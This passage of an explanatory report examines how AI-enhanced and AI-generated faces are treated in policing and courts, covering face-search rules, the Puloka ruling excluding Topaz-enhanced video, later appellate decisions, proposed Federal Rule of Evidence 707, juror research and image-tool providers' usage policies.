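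Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after his arrest (69 in the complaint, a miscount). Jacksonville's sheriff has said that if an officer came to him with a face recognition hit as grounds for arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office". But this officer also had a line-up. His department's written policy called search results "strictly investigative leads" and required the agency to make its own identification, without explaining what would count as one. He could have believed the line-up met that requirement.

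A redrawn probe image would have made mistakes at several of these steps harder to notice. A sharp portrait would have hidden how little the phone pictures showed, and the tool might have drawn smooth skin whether or not the person in them had a scar. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) reported on another innocent man whom Jacksonville sheriff's officers arrested in connection with face recognition.

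### Rules on probe images

In 2019 Garvie found no rules on which pictures US police could submit to a face search. Since then, Washington State and Maryland have passed laws covering part of the problem, and standards bodies have issued guidance on the rest.

Washington State's *RCW 43.386.080* forbids police to identify anyone by a face search based on "a sketch or other manually produced image". Its next subsection says they may not "substantively manipulate an image" for a search in a way inconsistent with the software provider's "intended use and training". Pasting in a model's lips would probably break this rule. Redrawing the face with a chatbot would too, unless the provider had designed its software for such pictures.

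The Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 808 (Senate Bill 182)* (2024) likewise bans searches with "a sketch or manually produced image", but doesn't mention altered photographs. It is unclear whether either law covers computer-drawn faces. A court could decide that a portrait ChatGPT made from a witness's description is manually produced because an officer typed the instructions, or that it isn't because no hand drew it. The same question arises for portraits generated from DNA.

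Maryland is stricter about what happens after the search. Prosecutors can use a result to obtain a warrant or at a preliminary hearing only if they also have "additional, independently obtained evidence", and they cannot use it at trial. If officers break the rules on searches, courts must generally exclude the result and any evidence that came from it. Officers may not tell a witness before a line-up that face recognition identified the suspect. The state must also disclose which systems and databases police searched, and which results they followed up. The list does not include the probe image or any edits to it, so a defendant could learn that a search had identified them without learning that part of the face was invented.

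The law doesn't specify whether a line-up built around the match counts as independent evidence. According to the ACLU's complaint, Detroit and Indiana resolve this by prohibiting arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up. At least twenty other jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police face recognition altogether.

Professional guidance deals with altered photographs more directly, and much of it comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG). Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers* describes it as a group of more than 50 police and intelligence organisations and businesses, including companies that make face recognition software. According to NIST's summary of the group's standards, examiners should "always use the original image as the basis for a final opinion".

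ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024) allows operators to process a poor probe image before a search, although ASTM warns that this can make results worse with some systems. Operators must keep records and use the unedited image when deciding whether a candidate is the person pictured.

NIST's January 2026 guidance permits generative AI processing but calls for "extreme caution". This is partly because a redrawn face may produce high match scores for strangers, and because the tool's training images may lead it to change the subject's apparent race or age.

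| Rule | Sketches | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State law | Banned | Banned if the change is substantive and the software provider did not intend it |
| Maryland law | Banned | Not mentioned |
| ASTM standard | Not its subject | Allowed, with records and a comparison against the original |
| NIST guidance | Not its subject | Generative tools allowed with "extreme caution" and a comparison against the original |

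Comparing candidates with the original photograph prevents an invented mouth from counting as evidence for a match, but the mouth still affects which candidates the search returns. If the original is very blurred, several candidates may fit it, including some whom the system found only because of the invented mouth. With a DNA portrait, there is no original photograph to compare them with.

### What the vendors sell

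Washington's limit on altered photographs depends on what the provider intended, so a vendor could make redrawn faces lawful there by adding an enhancement tool to its search software. In October 2021 Clearview AI, whose system searches billions of photographs collected from the web, said it was developing two such tools, one to sharpen blurred faces and one to fill in the part of a face behind a mask. Both would use machine learning to guess the missing detail. Hoan Ton-That, the company's chief executive at the time, said users should label enhanced pictures and take extra care with the results. The announcement does not show that police ever used either tool on a case.

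Other companies had encouraged the use of altered probe images earlier. Vigilant Solutions marketed a way to make a "proxy image" from a sketch, and Cognitec promoted searching with sketches using its software, the same software that did so badly in the test by Klum and colleagues.

IDEMIA (2025), which also sells face recognition to police, recommends a procedure that would have slowed the Dillon investigation. An examiner searches with the probe image and studies the candidates. Two other experts then review the result blind, and investigators receive a lead only if all three agree. This protects well against one careless or overconfident examiner. However, if the probe image is a redrawn face, all the examiners will see the same invented features, and their agreement will be much weaker evidence than it seems unless they also have the original image.

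## State of Washington v. Puloka (2024)

In March 2024, a Washington State judge barred jurors from seeing a video that a defence expert had sharpened with AI. The defendant, Joshua Puloka, had shot three people dead outside a bar near Seattle in 2021 and was claiming self-defence. The state's limits on altered photographs cover police face searches, not the images lawyers show to a jury.

Puloka did not deny firing, so the dispute was over what happened, not anyone's identity. The court's reasoning still applies to faces, because software that uses patterns learned from other images to fill in a blurred hand does the same with a blurred mouth.

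### Ten seconds of phone video

The shooting, outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, also hurt three other people, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines*. A bystander filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone and shared the clip on Snapchat. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, the defence was that Puloka had tried to calm a fight, then fired to protect himself, and had not meant to kill his opponent or the two bystanders. A clearer view of who moved first could have greatly strengthened or weakened that account.

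Puloka's lawyers hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and film-maker who had worked with video since 1993 but had no forensic training. He ran the clip through Topaz Video AI, made by Topaz Labs, and then through the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro. He testified that the original had low resolution, heavy motion blur and blocky edges, and that Topaz made it sharper and smoother.

According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024), prosecutors called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who teaches at the FBI National Academy. CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka* describes how he compared the original and enhanced versions and found that objects had not kept their original shapes and colours. The enhancement had also erased traces that analysts use to work out how a phone stored each frame. A video file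 stores some frames whole and others as changes from the frames around them, so part of a frame may be a copy from a slightly different moment. An analyst who cannot tell which frames were stored whole may misjudge when a hand moved.

Fredericks also testified that the enhanced frames had about sixteen times as many pixels as the originals. This figure, which most accounts of the case repeat, is the weakest part of the evidence. Enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction always gives sixteen pixels for every recorded one, even with the conventional methods that Fredericks endorsed. Resch, in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, suggests that defence lawyers ask an opposing expert whether the added pixels existed in the camera's original capture. The answer would also be no for bicubic interpolation. The changed shapes are much better evidence, because interpolation may blur an object or give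 it jagged edges but does not redraw it. The changed colours are harder to interpret, because Premiere Pro can also alter colours.

### Which experts have to accept a method

Washington courts apply a test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector. Evidence based on a new scientific method is admissible only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. The judge therefore does not have to decide alone whether the method works.

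Federal courts and most states have replaced *Frye* with the 1993 *Daubert* standard, according to SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025). Under *Daubert*, judges consider whether a method is generally accepted, whether it can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is and whether standards govern its use. They can weigh these factors flexibly. Puloka's lawyers would probably have lost under *Daubert* too, because they offered no validation tests.

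Under *Frye*, whether evidence is admissible depends heavily on whose acceptance counts. Puloka's lawyers argued that video producers generally accepted the Topaz tool. Film-makers did use it. Cizek's *Detail Versus Fidelity* mentions a documentary director who enlarged 25 hours of poor footage with it. But film-makers can accept a tool because its output looks good, while a jury needs the output to be accurate.

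### The order of 29 March 2024

Judge Leroy McCullough of King County Superior Court found that using AI to enhance video for a criminal trial was a novel technique. *Frye* therefore applied, and the defence, which offered the video, had to prove that the technique was generally accepted.

McCullough then held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports his findings that these analysts had not peer-reviewed Topaz's tools, could not reproduce the results and did not generally accept the method. The defence had cited no appellate decision approving AI-enhanced video at a trial and no article supporting its use there. The defence's expert did not know which videos Topaz had used to train the software or whether the software used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque.

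That was enough to exclude the video, but McCullough also applied Washington's rules of evidence. Rule 702 requires expert evidence to be reliable and to help the jury, and he found the video did not meet that standard. On relevance (Rule 401), he wrote that the video "uses opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Rule 403 lets a judge exclude even relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. McCullough thought the video could confuse jurors and lead to a long "trial within a trial" about how the software worked.

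The jury saw the original clip, which another defence expert could use in his testimony. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced in June to life without parole.

McCullough's phrase about opaque methods combines two objections, that the method is opaque and that its output shows the model's guesses. If a company published its model, training videos and settings, any analyst could rerun the process and get identical frames. The method would no longer be opaque, but the frames would still show the model's guesses. PULSE's code was public, and it still turned a photo of Obama into a white man's face. For faces, the guessing is the more serious fault, because a defendant gains little from knowing how a program produced the wrong face.

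### Topaz's own advice

The maker of the software agreed that lawyers should not use it this way. On Topaz's user forum, in a thread called *Using Topaz AI for Legal Video Work*, a company that makes videos for law firms asked whether the software changed a recording or only made it clearer. The company had already used it on several surveillance videos, including one of somebody tripping over an object. One reply said "we strongly do not recommend" using Video AI for any forensic or legal purpose. Resch's *Digital Parallel Construction* attributes the reply to Topaz Labs and dates it to March 2024, the month of the ruling.

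Other users in the thread said the software had given a refrigerator the texture of skin and added faces to hair, grass and gravel. One warned that if text is unreadable in the original but readable in the output, every word comes from the training data.

Yang told Cizek that the company's tools range from faithful to creative. The most faithful keep the recorded pixels and infer new ones from the surrounding texture. The most creative detect that the picture shows a man, estimate his ethnicity and generate detail to match. A court might have reason to treat these tools differently, but Racherbaeumer could not say whether his was generative. Yang would not disclose the training data, which he called part of the company's "secret sauce", so a better-prepared witness would also have struggled to describe it.

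Yang remembered the defence wanting to prove that the person in the video was somebody else. Accounts of the court record describe a claim of self-defence, so he seems to have misremembered the case.

### What forensic guidance accepts

Forensic video analysis is a small profession. The Law Enforcement and Emergency Services Video Association (LEVA) trains and certifies many analysts, and SWGDE writes much of their guidance. SWGDE's *Current Documents* lists its guide to resizing pictures with a date of December 2025, but the guide is still version 1.1, approved in September 2022. Its advice on machine learning therefore predates many of today's image generators.

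For conventional enlargement, the guide recommends choosing the interpolation method to suit the task. SWGDE suggests nearest-neighbour for small objects, such as a weapon in a person's hand, because viewers can see from the visible blocks how few pixels the camera recorded. For larger objects, the smoother methods may look more natural. Analysts should have both the original and the enlarged version ready in court.

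The guide only urges caution about machine learning, because it can be hard to identify what the software did and to repeat it accurately. SWGDE's *Artificial Intelligence Trends in Video Analysis* explicitly takes no position for or against using AI to process digital evidence. Fredericks testified that SWGDE had issued warnings about AI enhancement in court, which overstates these documents. McCullough did not need a ban, though, because *Frye* required the defence to prove acceptance, and a published caution is far from proof of acceptance.

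ASTM's standard and NIST's guidance on altered probe images also stop short of a ban, provided that examiners go back to the original.

Courts had accepted conventional enhancement long before Puloka's trial. SWGDE lists a 1996 Pennsylvania case in which a Chevrolet representative identified a vehicle's make and model from enhanced pictures. In 2022 a federal judge in Montana admitted enhanced stills as duplicates, copies that a court may treat like the original. Resch argues that a version made with generative AI cannot qualify, because a duplicate must reproduce the original accurately. If Resch is right, whoever offers the video would have to defend it as an expert's reconstruction and show that the method is reliable.

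### The zoom dispute in the Rittenhouse trial

Lawyers have challenged even ordinary zooming in court. In November 2021 Kyle Rittenhouse stood trial for shooting three men, two fatally, during unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. While cross-examining him, prosecutors wanted to enlarge video by pinching the screen of an iPad. According to SWGDE, the defence objected that nobody had explained the method to the jury, and the judge agreed. Prosecutors could show the enlarged video only if they explained how the iPad calculated the extra pixels. Secplicity (2021) noted that it was unclear whether the pictures the jury received had been processed with bicubic interpolation, one of the methods under discussion.

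A strict rule against pixels the camera did not record would be unworkable. Forensic Focus' *Image Enhancement Is an Essential Part of Forensic Video Analysis* notes that software must interpolate whenever a screen and a picture have different numbers of pixels. So even showing the untouched original on a courtroom television would usually break the rule.

The judge was still entitled to ask for an explanation, because conventional enlargement can mislead too. In *Rodd v. Raritan Radiologic Associates* (2004), a court found that magnification had distorted medical films. Details that were sharp in the originals had blurred, and experts for both sides had trouble reading the enlargements.

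By contrast, prosecutors can answer an objection like the one in the Rittenhouse trial by preparing the enlargement beforehand, naming the rule used to make it, and letting the other side repeat the process.

| Question | Conventional enlargement | Topaz Video AI in Puloka's case |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the new pixels? | Nearby recorded pixels and a fixed rule | Recorded pixels and patterns learned from other videos |
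| Can an expert explain the method? | Yes, the rules are public | The defence expert could not |
| Can another analyst repeat it? | Yes, with very similar results | The court found that forensic analysts could not |
| Do forensic analysts accept it? | Yes, for decades | The defence did not show that they did |

### Showing jurors both versions

The best argument for admitting the video is that jurors would also have had the original. Racherbaeumer could have told them that software had guessed some of the detail, and prosecutors could have cross-examined him. Courts already let lawyers show animated reconstructions of accidents, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 that AI video should likewise serve as a visual aid. A defendant facing life in prison also has a strong claim to present his account as clearly as he can. And software that combines a clip's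 many frames could in principle reveal movement that really occurred.

An AI-enhanced video, unlike a cartoon car, still looks like a recording. Amped Software's *Fifty Shades of Fake* (2026) compares a sharp photograph of Tommy Lee Jones with a small version that AI has enlarged, and acknowledges that the differences may be subtle. An expert quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) thinks people trust a poor image as an accurate match once AI has processed it. This is an opinion, not an experimental result, but it fits the behaviour of people who compared Tyler Robinson's booking photograph with invented faces.

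Having the original does not solve the problem either. Jurors can use it to check a detail only if it is clear enough that they have little need for the enhanced version. The enhanced version could still draw attention to a detail that the camera recorded but people overlook, though brightening, interpolation or merging frames will often bring that out without a generative model.

Researchers could test which side is right by staging scuffles and filming each one with both a distant phone and a good camera close by. Some volunteers would watch only the phone clip, and others would also watch an AI-enhanced copy. All would then answer questions such as who reached for a pocket first. If the second group answered more accurately, and was no more confident when wrong, courts would have a good reason to admit such videos alongside the originals.

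### How far the order reaches

McCullough's order is a trial court decision, so it binds no other court, though other judges may follow it if they find it persuasive. When Resch wrote about it in early 2026, no appellate court had reversed it. Rule-makers and other judges have since considered AI evidence.

The ruling also excluded evidence that a defendant wanted to use, under the same rule that would protect a suspect from a prosecutor's invented portrait. A defence lawyer could reasonably complain that the community whose acceptance Puloka needed has close ties to the police, since SWGDE's members include law-enforcement agencies. Fredericks testified that he had appeared about equally often for each side, which eases some of the concern about him but not about the profession. The stronger answer to the complaint is that forensic analysts were asking the right question, which is whether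 the picture preserves what the camera recorded.

Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* suggests that a court might decide differently if there were no usable original, or if a witness could explain the software properly. Better testimony could matter, but the lack of a usable original is a poor reason to admit an enhanced version, because the worse the recording, the more the software has to invent.

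General acceptance can also change. Newman (2024) reports in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually. A tool that performed well in tests on realistic footage, with published error rates, would have a much stronger case for admission than the one McCullough considered. For faces, those tests would have to measure how often the tool makes one person look like another.

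The ruling also concerns what jurors see, not how police find a suspect. Resch describes a hypothetical robbery in which an officer uses AI to make a smeared number plate readable, traces the owner and then writes that he read the plate himself. If the officer swore to that account to obtain a warrant, the defence could challenge it as misleading, provided it knew about the AI. A redrawn face could lead police to a name in the same way, and prosecutors might never show the image in court. Resch therefore advises lawyers to go beyond asking whether police used AI and to request every version of the picture, the software and settings behind each one, and the full list of candidates from any face search.

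## Court rulings and evidence rules since Puloka (2024–2026)

Criminal Legal News calls Judge McCullough's order the first major ruling on AI-enhanced video, but nobody in that case disputed who was on screen. No court anywhere seems to have decided whether an AI-enhanced or AI-reconstructed face can prove identity at trial or in a warrant application. Such a ruling may have gone unnoticed, since many trial orders are unpublished and reports in languages other than English are easy to miss.

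The nearest case is from New York. *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*, published by internetcases, reports that investigators identified a man accused of harassment with face recognition run by the city's fire department, bypassing the police's approved methods. The line-up that led to his identification included a digitally altered photograph. He asked the court to dismiss the charge because prosecutors had withheld evidence and denied him a speedy trial. The case was dismissed, and those grounds did not require a ruling on what an altered photograph can prove.

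Two other courts have ruled on face searches of ordinary pictures. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that in January 2025 a Cleveland judge compared a match to an anonymous informant's tip, which cannot justify a search warrant by itself. The case was still before the courts in April 2026, according to a brief from NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors must identify any face recognition technology used in an investigation and explain how police used it, even if they will not mention it at trial, The Jersey Vindicator reports. A full explanation ought to include any redrawing of the probe image, although it isn't clear that the court considered this.

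### Authentication and reliability

Authentication requires showing that a picture is what the person offering it says it is. A generated face can easily meet that requirement and still fail on reliability, which depends on whether the method that produced it can show what it is supposed to show.

If an officer gives a chatbot a blurred frame from a shop's camera and prosecutors want to show the jury the sharp face it returns, the officer can testify to the frame he used, the request he typed and the portrait he received. That testimony is good evidence that the chatbot produced the portrait, but it is no evidence that the mouth in the portrait is the robber's.

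| Picture | Authentication | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | Did the shop's camera record this that night? | Usually not in dispute, though the picture may show very little |
| Enlargement by interpolation | Did the examiner make it from that recording? | The rule is public and others can repeat it |
| Generated portrait | Did the tool make it from that recording? | How often do the tool's portraits look like the real person? |
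| Deepfake offered as a recording | Did any camera record this? | Does not arise, because the picture fails authentication |

How a lawyer describes the picture can change which test matters. If prosecutors call the portrait a photograph of the robber, it fails authentication because no camera took it, but if they call it a reconstruction, the argument should move to whether it is reliable.

US federal rules blur the line between authenticity and reliability. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what its proponent claims. But one of the rule's examples, 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces an accurate result, which is close to a reliability test. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses an October 2025 memo to the federal rules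 committee that criticised the example for this reason but also warned that deleting it might make simple machine output harder to authenticate.

### Iowa: a possible deepfake

On 9 October 2026, in *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction that depended partly on a video of unknown origin. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes the case. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the recording and could not trace the file's history.

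The court held that these details were enough to authenticate the video without testimony from anyone who had witnessed the abuse or operated the camera. The defence also argued that the video was a copy, which a court should not accept when there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. But the defence lawyer pointed only to well-known deepfakes and had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court held that speculation did not raise a genuine question.

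The opposite rule would let any defendant exclude any recording by mentioning AI, which would give the liar's dividend legal force. The ruling is harder on a defendant who suspects that police enhanced the footage, because he needs some evidence that they altered this particular picture, and the police are the people most likely to have it. If the camera itself redrew the face, even they may not know. Disclosure of the kind New Jersey requires would help him more than a stricter authentication rule.

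Iowa sets a low threshold for admitting recordings, even when a party claims that someone has altered one. A defendant named Talley asked the state's courts to use a more technical test from a 1974 federal decision. The Court of Appeals of Iowa (2024) replied that Iowa courts declined to adopt that test in 1978 and instead consider whether a recording is accurate and trustworthy. That standard could still exclude a generated face if the judge took "accurate" to refer to the person's features and not just to the file.

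### Arizona: an AI version of the victim

In *State v. Horcasitas*, a jury convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting and killing Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an openly AI-generated Pelkey spoke words that she had written. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the figure began by explaining that it was a version of him "recreated through AI", called the video a true representation of who he was, and told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness.

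The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and added that he felt the forgiveness was genuine. He then imposed a sentence of ten and a half years, the maximum and more than prosecutors had requested.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. Horcasitas had not objected to the video at the hearing, so he had to show fundamental error, a demanding standard, and the court found that he had. The judges objected that the video presented Pelkey's thoughts as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" while showing him speaking them himself, and said that no disclaimer could cure this. Brown's *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026) notes that the court did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the same video.

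The weakest part of the ruling is its account of the harm. The AI figure preached forgiveness, and Lang remarked that he had not heard it ask for the maximum sentence, yet he imposed the maximum. The appeals court acknowledged that the record doesn't show precisely how the video affected the sentence, but it was sure the video had played a role. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but the opinion's excerpts show him returning to it several times.

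Wales is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing, which she expects Lang to conduct. She said reading them herself would be lawful, and nothing in the reported reasoning suggests otherwise. So the court objected mainly to who seemed to be speaking. A generated portrait of a suspect raises a similar problem, because a guess about his face looks like something the camera recorded.

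The opinion also gives reason for caution about relying on labels, such as the disclaimers on Goodyear's suspect pictures. An experienced judge heard the figure explain that it was artificial and still responded to its forgiveness as Pelkey's own. But the court's remark about disclaimers concerned a figure that claimed to speak truly for a dead man. A portrait labelled as one of several possible reconstructions makes a much smaller claim, and the ruling does not settle whether a label would be enough in that case. The ruling also concerned a sentencing, with no jury present and nobody's identity in doubt.

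### Alberta: a judge compares two faces

On 19 January 2026 Alberta's Court of Appeal overturned Gerald Benn's two murder convictions and acquitted him after more than five years in custody. The case did not involve AI, but of the decisions in this section it bears most directly on identifying a stranger.

A security camera on a nearby building filmed the August 2020 shooting in Calgary, but the distance and angle left only pixelated images of the gunman, according to The Canadian Press (2026). The trial judge, Nick Devlin, who sat without a jury, thought that neither the video nor the physical evidence was enough alone, but that together they proved guilt. The physical evidence came from two bags in the gunman's vehicle. CBC's *Calgary man convicted in double murder freed* (2026) reports that one bag had 27 fingerprints, four of them Benn's and the other 23 unidentified. His DNA was on the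 second bag, with no evidence of when or how it got there. The gunman had touched the car with bare hands, but Benn's fingerprints were not on it.

Devlin had compared the footage with sharp pictures of Benn taken during his arrest and found similarities. The appeal judges saw a "unique danger" in this, writing that someone who compares a poor image of an unknown person with a good one of the prime suspect "would unconsciously expect to see significant similarities between the two".

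A hypothetical example shows how much worse a generated portrait could make this. Suppose the gunman must be one of 20 men who had handled the bags, and the pixelated footage would fit one innocent man in five. Benn fits, but so would about four of the other 19, so the chance that he is the gunman is about 21%. Now suppose a tool sharpens the footage into a portrait that happens to resemble Benn, and the judge assumes that only one innocent man in 1,000 would fit it. The same calculation now gives 98%, but the camera recorded nothing more, so the extra certainty comes from treating invented features as recorded ones.

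Alberta's judges did not forbid such comparisons. Canada's Supreme Court had held in *R. v. Nikolovski* (1996) that a judge or jury may identify someone from a video alone if it is clear enough and has been shown to be unaltered. It would be hard for an AI-enhanced face to meet the second condition. English courts also allow comparison, with warnings. In *R v Thomas Lewin*, which went to appeal in 2026, the trial judge told jurors that they could compare the defendant with the footage, but that an honest and convinced person can be mistaken and that poor footage might affect their ability to compare. These warnings would be of little use to jurors who had seen only a sharpened version, because they could not tell how poor the original footage was.

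### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

US federal judges test expert evidence for reliability under Rule 702, but a lawyer might try to avoid the test by offering a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. According to the text quoted by Law360, if a party offers machine-generated evidence "without an expert witness" and the evidence "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness", the court could admit it only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The law firm Proskauer says the rule exempts simple instruments such as thermometers and scales.

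A chatbot's portrait of a robber would seem to fall under the rule, since a person who claimed to reconstruct a face from a blur would be giving an expert opinion. The requirements fit the problem quite well:

- The evidence must help the jury.
- It must rest on sufficient facts or data. A face 20 pixels wide may not be enough.
- It must come from reliable principles and methods, so the party offering it would need tests of how closely the tool's faces resemble real people.
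- Those methods must suit the facts of the case. Good results on sharp studio photographs would not count for much if the footage was dark.

The rule would have made no difference in Puloka's case, even in a federal court, because his lawyers did call an expert.

Critics objected to the proposal on several grounds. According to Proskauer's summary of *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), the formal comment of the American Association for Justice, a national lawyers' association, the group argued that the rule was too broad and could subject routine evidence, such as location data and surveillance footage, to a higher standard. Applying that standard to most footage would waste a court's time, but it would be reasonable for footage from a camera that redraws faces, and the rule would need to distinguish between the two.

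Other critics thought the rule too narrow because it covers only evidence that the offering party admits came from a machine. An officer who believes he only sharpened a photo might never mention AI. Some commentators feared that poorer litigants could not afford the experts needed to defend or attack a complex system. That is a reasonable concern for a defendant facing a generated portrait, but he is worse off if the jury sees the portrait without any test.

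The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the proposal. It argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative future need. The American Bar Association also called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on a generated face, which gives the Justice Department's argument some support. But police have already published such faces, and it would be odd to wait for a conviction based on one before adopting a rule.

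Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026 and drew more than 70 written submissions. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), dated 17 May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for the time being. The committee had revised the text and planned to study it further, together with deepfakes. In June the Standing Committee, which oversees changes to all the federal court rules, sent the proposal back.

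The committee is also considering a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. According to Baker Botts, another law firm, the party objecting to a recording would first have to make a threshold showing that AI had fabricated it. The other party would then have to prove that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the present one. Amyda's lawyer, who had no evidence about the particular video, would have failed at the first step. The draft would do little about an openly enhanced face, because nobody is presenting it as an untouched recording.

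The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Rule 707 was not in force in December 2026. A revised version would still need approval from the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress could then block it, so it is unlikely to take effect before December 2028.

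### State law and the EU's AI Act

States can act without waiting for the federal committee. A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who knew or should have known that evidence was artificially manipulated breaches this duty by offering it without disclosing the manipulation. This would discourage lawyers from presenting an enhanced face as an original image. But a lawyer who openly labelled the face as enhanced would comply however little it resembled the real person, because the law leaves reliability to the ordinary evidence rules.

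The European Union's AI Act regulates AI tools according to their intended purpose and leaves each country to decide what its courts admit. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that identify people at a distance by face, those that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, and those that help judges interpret facts and law. Providers must test and document the accuracy of high-risk systems, keep logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Police who search recorded footage by face for a convicted person or suspect will generally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, except when first identifying a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. They may not base a decision that harms someone solely on the search result. An amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

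A tool that only sharpens faces does not clearly fit any item on the list, because it produces a picture but does not identify anyone or judge whether evidence is reliable. If a vendor built it into face search software, the duties would probably cover it as part of that system. An officer who pasted a frame into an ordinary chatbot and ran the result through a regulated search system would be using a chatbot that its maker never intended for police searches. Accuracy tests of that search system on real photographs would not cover details the chatbot had invented.

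### How jurors judge processed video

No published experiment seems to have tested how jurors weigh an AI-enhanced face, but research on slow-motion video gives some reason for concern. Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse (2016) showed people footage of a real shooting, either at normal speed or slowed down. Those who watched in slow motion were more likely to think that the gunman had meant to kill, even though slow motion adds nothing to the images and the viewers knew the footage was slowed. Seeing both versions reduced the effect but did not remove it, which weakens the argument that jurors can safely watch an enhanced video as long as they also see the original.

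Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists who study misinformation, tested warnings more directly. They showed volunteers a deepfake of a person confessing to wrongdoing, and many who had read that the video was fake still let it influence their judgement of the person's guilt. The effect on an identification could be smaller, because an AI-sharpened jaw is less dramatic than a confession, or larger, because jurors may remember the face but forget which details the expert told them to ignore.

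The Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder launched in April 2025 with a meeting of experts in law, forensics, journalism and human rights. The resulting report, *Video's Day in Court*, recommends that judges learn how to assess video, that courts tell jurors plainly how to weigh it, and that evidence made with AI face extra checks before a jury sees it. The experiments suggest that an instruction may come too late if jurors have already seen a generated face. A judge would do better to settle the image's reliability at a hearing without the jury, as McCullough did.

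The report also recommends a system for storing and retrieving video evidence over the long term. According to the full text from the University of Colorado Boulder, courts and police keep recordings on scattered servers, discs and VHS tapes, without common standards for cataloguing them, and researchers may have to ask individual lawyers for copies. Until that changes, nobody can count how many enhanced faces juries have been shown without an objection.

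## What image-tool providers allow and what they should refuse

A judge can keep a generated face away from a jury, but most of the faces described so far never reached a court. The companies that make the tools can act earlier by refusing to draw the face, returning something less than a finished portrait, or marking the portrait as invented. In December 2026, the general usage rules of xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Adobe did not directly address requests to sharpen or unmask a stranger's face. The closest rules mostly apply to users who mean to deceive or harass, but many of the people who spread these portraits believed them.

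### The written rules

The policy for Grok comes from SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI. The other policies are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Adobe's generative AI guidelines (2026). ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates Anthropic's current version to 12 November 2026.

| Company | Date of rules | Closest rules | Why they may miss a stranger's redrawn face |
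|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXSI | 14 August 2026 | No doxing, fabricated identities or evidence, or showing a person in a false light | The user may think the face is real, and doxing starts only when someone looks for or publishes a name |
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | No use of a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity | An invented face may not be a likeness of the person |
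| Google | 17 December 2024 | No use of biometrics without legally required consent, and no tracking of people without consent | Drawing a mouth is not clearly a use of biometrics |
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | No unmasking of anonymous people in order to harass, surveil or harm them | The user may have another aim |
| Adobe | 15 May 2026 | No misleading content that could lead to real-world harm, and no privacy violations | The guidelines don't mention restoring faces |

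Rules against misleading people work badly when the user is also misled. The Utah sheriff who posted Grok's portrait of the Kirk suspect seems to have mistaken it for a clearer photograph. Requiring disclosure doesn't solve the problem either. SpaceXSI requires users to be transparent about their use of AI, and one X user did disclose that Grok had removed the mask from an image of the agent who shot Renee Good, but the face was still wrong.

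Rules on likeness protect the person pictured, but an invented face may look like somebody else. People accused Steven Grove, a gun shop owner, of the Good shooting. He resembled the portraits Grok made, although nobody had asked it to draw him. It is hard to say whose consent the user would have needed.

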